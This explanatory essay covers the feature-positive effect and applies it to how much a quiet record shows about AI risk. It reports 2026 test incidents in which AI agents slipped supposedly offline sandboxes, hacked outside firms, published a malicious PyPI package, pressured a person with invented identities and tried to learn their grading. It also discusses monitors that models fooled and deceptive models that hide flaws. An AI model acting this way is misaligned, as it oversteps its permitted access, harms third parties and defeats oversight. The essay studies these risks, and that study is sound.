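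Neither experiment shows what the correct change would have been. Finding fingerprints, for example, should count for more than finding none, because a guilty person may well leave none, while an innocent stranger is very unlikely to leave any. Police line-ups are a better test because researchers have measured both error rates. In earlier data that Eerland cites, witnesses picked out the suspect 84% of the time when the suspect was guilty and 60% of the time when the suspect was innocent. Being picked out therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.4, while not being picked out divides them by 2.5.

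According to Eerland, courts and police nevertheless tend to treat identifications as more informative than failures to identify anyone. One reason may be that a failure to identify someone is easy to explain away, for example by poor memory. Rassin (2013) found that people could think of more alternative explanations for why a witness identified nobody than for why a witness picked out the suspect.

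The absence of a sign is evidence only if someone looked for it. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, a study of jurors, uses gunshot residue to distinguish *negative* evidence from *missing* evidence. The evidence is negative if the police test a suspect's hands and find no residue, and missing if they never test. Jurors can't treat missing evidence as a sign that there was no residue. Likewise, a doctor who never asked about a symptom can't assume that the patient doesn't have it.

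### How neglecting absences leads to confirmation bias

Neglecting absences can also produce *confirmation bias*, in which people become more confident in an idea than the evidence justifies. People often test an idea by looking for things that should be present if it is true, which is called *positive testing*. This method is sound if they lower their confidence when those things are missing. Cherubini and colleagues explain that the bias arises when people test ideas this way but neglect what they fail to find.

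Suppose a doctor suspects a disease and checks for ten independent symptoms, each of which occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. A patient who doesn't have the disease will show three of them on average. If the doctor starts from even odds and counts only those three symptoms, the probability of the disease rises to 95%. If the doctor also counts the seven missing symptoms, it falls to about 0.3%.

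In this example, the error favours the suspected disease only because the doctor chose to look for its symptoms, and it can happen even if the doctor doesn't want that diagnosis to be right. If the doctor had looked for the symptoms of a rival disease, the same neglect of missing symptoms would have favoured the rival. Asking about the symptoms of both diseases would therefore make the error less one-sided, even if the doctor still paid too little attention to missing ones.

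There is less evidence that people who are prone to the feature-positive effect are also prone to confirmation bias. Rassin gave 78 students the test with the cat, then asked them to imagine that an object was hidden behind either a black door or a white one, that they had a hunch it was behind the black one, and that they could open one door to check. The 63% who chose the black door had shown a larger feature-positive effect, on average, than the rest. But choosing the black door wasn't a mistake, because opening either door would reveal where the object was. The result links the effect to a preference for looking where people expect to find something, which is only the first half of confirmation bias.

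### What reduces the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the effect. Rassin (2014), in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, reduced it by telling participants that the solution to a problem might lie in something being absent. But his participants had to discover a rule, and a hint about where to look makes that easier. People who already know the figures need instead to change how much weight they give to an absence, which may be harder.

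Eerland used the legal cases to test whether a warning changes how people weigh missing evidence. In the first experiment, 66 students read a case file that included several failed searches. Some also read that not finding evidence can be as informative as finding it. These students were more likely to mention a failed search among their reasons, but their estimates of guilt did not differ significantly from the other students' (72% and 76%). They apparently noticed the failed searches without giving them much more weight.

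In the second experiment, 69 students read about a different case, and the warning explained the bias with an example about DNA. This time the students who read the warning gave lower estimates than those who did not, 38.5% compared with 45.6%. It is hard to tell whether their judgment improved, because the example described people giving too little weight to evidence of innocence and may have just made the students more lenient. The case summary, as Eerland describes it, also contained no failed searches, so the students may have been treating missing evidence as negative evidence.

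Another approach is to turn the absence into the presence of something else. Rusconi, Crippa and Cherubini (2012), in *Moderators of the Feature-Positive Effect in Abstract Hypothesis-Evaluation Tasks*, compared features that disappear, such as a letter, with features that something else must replace. A shape that isn't red, for example, must be some other colour. The bias became smaller when the researchers used replaceable features and also stated how often each feature was present and absent. Stating these figures had not helped with the letters.

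A doctor could do something similar with bulging eyes, a sign of one form of thyroid disease, by recording that a patient's eyes look normal instead of not mentioning them. How much this would help is unclear, because the experiments used abstract problems, and even with replaceable features, people's most common answer was still to follow the present clues.

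## What "nothing has gone wrong yet" says about AI risk

People sometimes argue that AI must be fairly safe because nothing has gone badly wrong so far. This argument treats an absence as evidence, so its strength depends on what is absent. No AI system has killed very large numbers of people or permanently taken control away from humans. But smaller things have gone wrong. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

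### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the first case in July. It had been measuring how well two of its models could hack, in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. In a technical report, OpenAI describes how the models, working as agents that take many steps without human direction, got around this restriction and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part and that they were trying to find out how the test would grade them.

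Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company found a fourth case in August. In all four, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

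A similar error gave Meta's Muse Spark model access to the internet, where it exploited a security flaw at another company. *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) quotes Meta as blaming Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one agent in those tests invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code.

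All of this happened in tests, often with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic also found no sign that Claude had tried to hide its actions or had pursued any goal beyond the exercise. So the record includes a number of serious failures but no catastrophe.

### How people interpret the record

David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), wrote in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". His full post (Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025) makes a narrower argument than that sentence suggests. He says that pessimists expected a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that the leading models instead had similar abilities and kept overtaking one another. He added that "this could change".

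That is a reasonable use of an absence, because a theory that predicts a runaway leader should lose credibility when none appears. The absence is much weaker evidence about dangers that don't require a runaway leader, such as several companies building unsafe systems at about the same time.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares the case for existential risk with the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds no sustained self-improvement, no "autonomous strategic awareness" and no lethal misalignment that people could not correct. How reassuring this should be depends on whether the pessimists expected these things by 2025.

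Kapoor and Narayanan rely less on the argument that nothing has gone wrong yet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for making society more resilient to catastrophic risks and say they "have not tried to quantify probabilities". In slides on the same work, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for such risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." He also predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, and someone who expects slow change will think there is time to fix problems as they appear. After the incidents of 2026, the two described their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

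Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are not reassured by the lack of an AI catastrophe so far. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They expect the danger to come from systems much more capable than current ones. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Someone who holds this view would expect no catastrophe before such a system exists.

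The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, focuses more on what governments should do before the evidence is complete. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. People can accept this whether they think the risk is high or low, since it concerns the harm that could come from waiting.

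### How much four quiet years show

About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 without an AI catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 66% if the risk is 10% (0.9⁴) and 99.6% if it is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in favour of the lower risk, so the odds of the higher risk against the lower move from 50:50 to about 40:60.

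This is a real but small change. The person's estimate of the risk in the coming year, averaged over the two possibilities, falls from about 5% to about 4%. Someone who started 90% sure of the higher figure would still be 86% sure of it. Moving from even odds to 10:90 would take about 21 quiet years.

The record does even less to count against Yudkowsky and Soares, because their view also predicts that nothing catastrophic would have happened yet. Suppose a person gives equal probability to three views:

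| View | Chance of four quiet years | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 10% every year | 66% | 33% | 25% |
| The risk is 0.1% every year | 99.6% | 33% | 38% |
| There is no risk until systems are much more capable | 100% | 33% | 38% |

The quiet years make the third view slightly more likely, because they count against the idea that the risk was already high. But they don't help us choose between the second and third views.

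This also means supporters of the third view can't count the quiet years as evidence for their view over the view that AI is safe. A theory that predicts quiet until some unspecified date is hard to test unless it also predicts something earlier. The incidents might be such an early sign, but they are ambiguous. Models ignored evidence that they were attacking real systems, as a pessimist might expect. But Anthropic's models were still trying to complete the exercise they had been given, which fits the view that these are more familiar failures.

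Doctors have a standard way to estimate how high the risk of an event could be when it has not happened yet. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gave this "rule of three": if an event has not occurred in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can therefore rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

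Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for samples larger than 30. With only four years, we have to find the yearly risk p at which four quiet years would have just a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.53.

The upper limit is therefore a risk of 53% a year. Getting it below 1% would take about 300 quiet years.

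The 53% is a limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as pessimistic, and notes that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. It is also hard to estimate the risk from four years of data. If we start by treating every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the average estimate after four quiet years is 17%. Another common starting point, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, leads to 10%.

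Neither starting point uses any knowledge about AI. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions in this way, and recommends using all the information available. For AI, that would include how the systems work, how they behave in tests and how quickly they are improving. All of these calculations also assume that every year carries the same risk, and the systems' improvement is a reason to distrust that. The models of 2023 could do far less than those of 2026, so getting through 2023 without a disaster tells us little about how dangerous today's models are.

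### Whether anyone would have noticed

A catastrophe would be obvious to any survivors, but a model's misbehaviour in a test might go unnoticed. A lack of reported misbehaviour is evidence that the model behaved well only to the extent that someone would have noticed if it hadn't.

Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. A flawed model has a 50% chance of misbehaving during the test period, and a sound model never misbehaves. If monitoring catches 20% of misbehaviour, a flawed model has a 90% chance of getting through the test undetected. The probability of a flaw after a test that detects no misbehaviour is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47%, barely below the original 50%. If monitoring catches 95%, the probability falls to 34%.

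Even with perfect monitoring, detecting no misbehaviour would lower the probability of a flaw only to 33%, because half of all flawed models would behave well throughout the test. To learn more, the developer needs a test more likely to provoke misbehaviour. If 90% of flawed models misbehaved and monitoring caught 95% of cases, detecting no misbehaviour would lower the probability of a flaw to 13%.

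Repeating a test can also help, but only if each repeat has a new chance of revealing the flaw. Ten silent periods with the weak monitor would lower the probability to 26% if the periods were independent. But if the monitor can't detect this particular flaw, all ten periods will be silent even if the flaw is there, and the repeats will provide no further evidence.

Anthropic's experience shows how misleading an absence of reported incidents can be. Its fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. In June, the public record showed no break-ins by Claude, although at least one had already happened. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote, but it missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases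 as serious as the four. This result is much better evidence than the empty record in June, because the later search was much wider than the first and also found the four known incidents again.

Some misbehaviour is also harder to catch. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one at PyPI, because they treated as true Mythos 5's claim that it was only attacking a simulation. If the most serious misbehaviour is also the most persuasive, a monitor's overall catch rate will make the absence of alerts seem more reassuring than it is.

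Companies can improve these odds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring followed by a human response, with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Testing a monitor on known cases gives an estimate of how much it misses. Without that estimate, we can't tell how strongly a lack of alerts suggests that nothing has gone wrong.

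### Catastrophes that leave no survivors

Monitoring can't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people underestimate such risks when they look at history. Suppose a disaster had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 100 possible histories, 50 contain no disaster, 5 contain a disaster with survivors, and 45 leave no one to look back. People are alive to look back in 55 of these histories, and only 5 of those, or 9%, contain a disaster, although the true chance was 50%.

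Teruji Thomas replies in a working paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), that this does not bias the evidence in the way that survivorship usually does. One reason is that our survival is itself part of the evidence, since humanity is more likely to reach the present without a disaster if the risk was low. Survivors should therefore lower their estimate of the risk, even though they could not have observed the alternative.

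Thomas's position seems better for AI, because nobody in 2022 could assume that humanity would survive to 2026. The dispute also matters only for disasters that leave few or no survivors. An AI catastrophe that killed a million people would have left billions of witnesses, so its absence counts fully as evidence on either view.

### Which way the bias cuts

Taken alone, the feature-positive effect should make people too worried about AI rather than complacent. The fact that nothing has gone wrong yet is evidence of safety, even if weak, and people tend to neglect it because it is an absence. In the example with two possible levels of risk, people who neglected it would leave the probability of the higher level at 50% instead of lowering it to 40%. With good monitoring the error would be larger, because they should have lowered it to 34%.

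The incidents, by contrast, are present clues. People can easily remember a model uploading malicious software, but few will think about the transcripts in which nothing like that happened. The three incidents that Anthropic found in its first search involved six runs out of about 141,000.

Even so, we shouldn't read six in 141,000 as a failure rate, because cases where a model had no opportunity to attack a real system are little evidence of what it would do with one. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The incidents may therefore be few more because the opportunity rarely arose than because the models resisted it.

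The effect does favour complacency when people fail to notice a missing test or report. Someone reading a list of the tests a model has passed can easily overlook one that isn't there. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. To notice the gap, a reader would have had to think of the test unprompted, much as people in the card experiments had to think of the missing triangle. A published list of tests that a developer did not run would make such gaps easier to see.

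No study appears to have tested whether the feature-positive effect influences judgments of AI risk. Research on near misses may explain complacency better. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged managers whose projects had escaped failure by luck much as they judged managers whose projects had simply succeeded. People who knew about near misses also made riskier choices, because they treated a lucky escape as a sign that the system was safe.

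The effect of a near miss also depends on how people see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin report in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that near misses made people less cautious when they saw them as disasters that had not happened, and more cautious when they saw them as disasters that had almost happened.

OpenAI may also have had near misses before its breach. In May, its agents were already communicating with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised an internal software store and caused an outage. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. This fits the research on near misses, but staff may also have been busy or unaware of what the signs meant. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov,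 2026), Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, said she was "taken aback" by how long the companies had taken to detect such behaviour.

People also tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), where some people read the probabilities in a gamble and others learned them by sampling its outcomes. This is partly because small samples often miss rare events. Someone who samples a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Similarly, if a serious AI accident had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would be a 66% chance of seeing none in four years.

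This could make people complacent about AI, since they haven't experienced an AI catastrophe themselves. But most people have heard or read warnings about AI, and in Hertwig's experiments, people who read about a rare outcome tended to give it too much weight. It is not yet known which tendency is stronger for AI.

### Treating silence as a warning

People can also make the opposite error and treat a quiet record as evidence of danger. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified to a congressional committee in favour of removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, but Warren called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He believed saboteurs were holding back until they could strike together.

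Yudkowsky discusses this case in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). Warren would surely have treated sabotage as evidence of a plot, so he could not consistently treat its absence as evidence of one too. Saboteurs might well have waited, but a quiet period was still more likely if there were none.

It is easy to make the same mistake with AI, because a deceptive model might behave well during tests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is sound, a 25% chance that it has a flaw that tests would reveal, and a 25% chance that it has a flaw it would hide. If the tests find nothing, we can rule out the first kind of flaw. The probability of a hidden flaw rises from 25% to 33%, so it makes sense to worry more about deception, but the total probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 33%. Likewise, Warren could have concluded that any saboteurs were probably patient, but he should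 also have become less confident that there were any.
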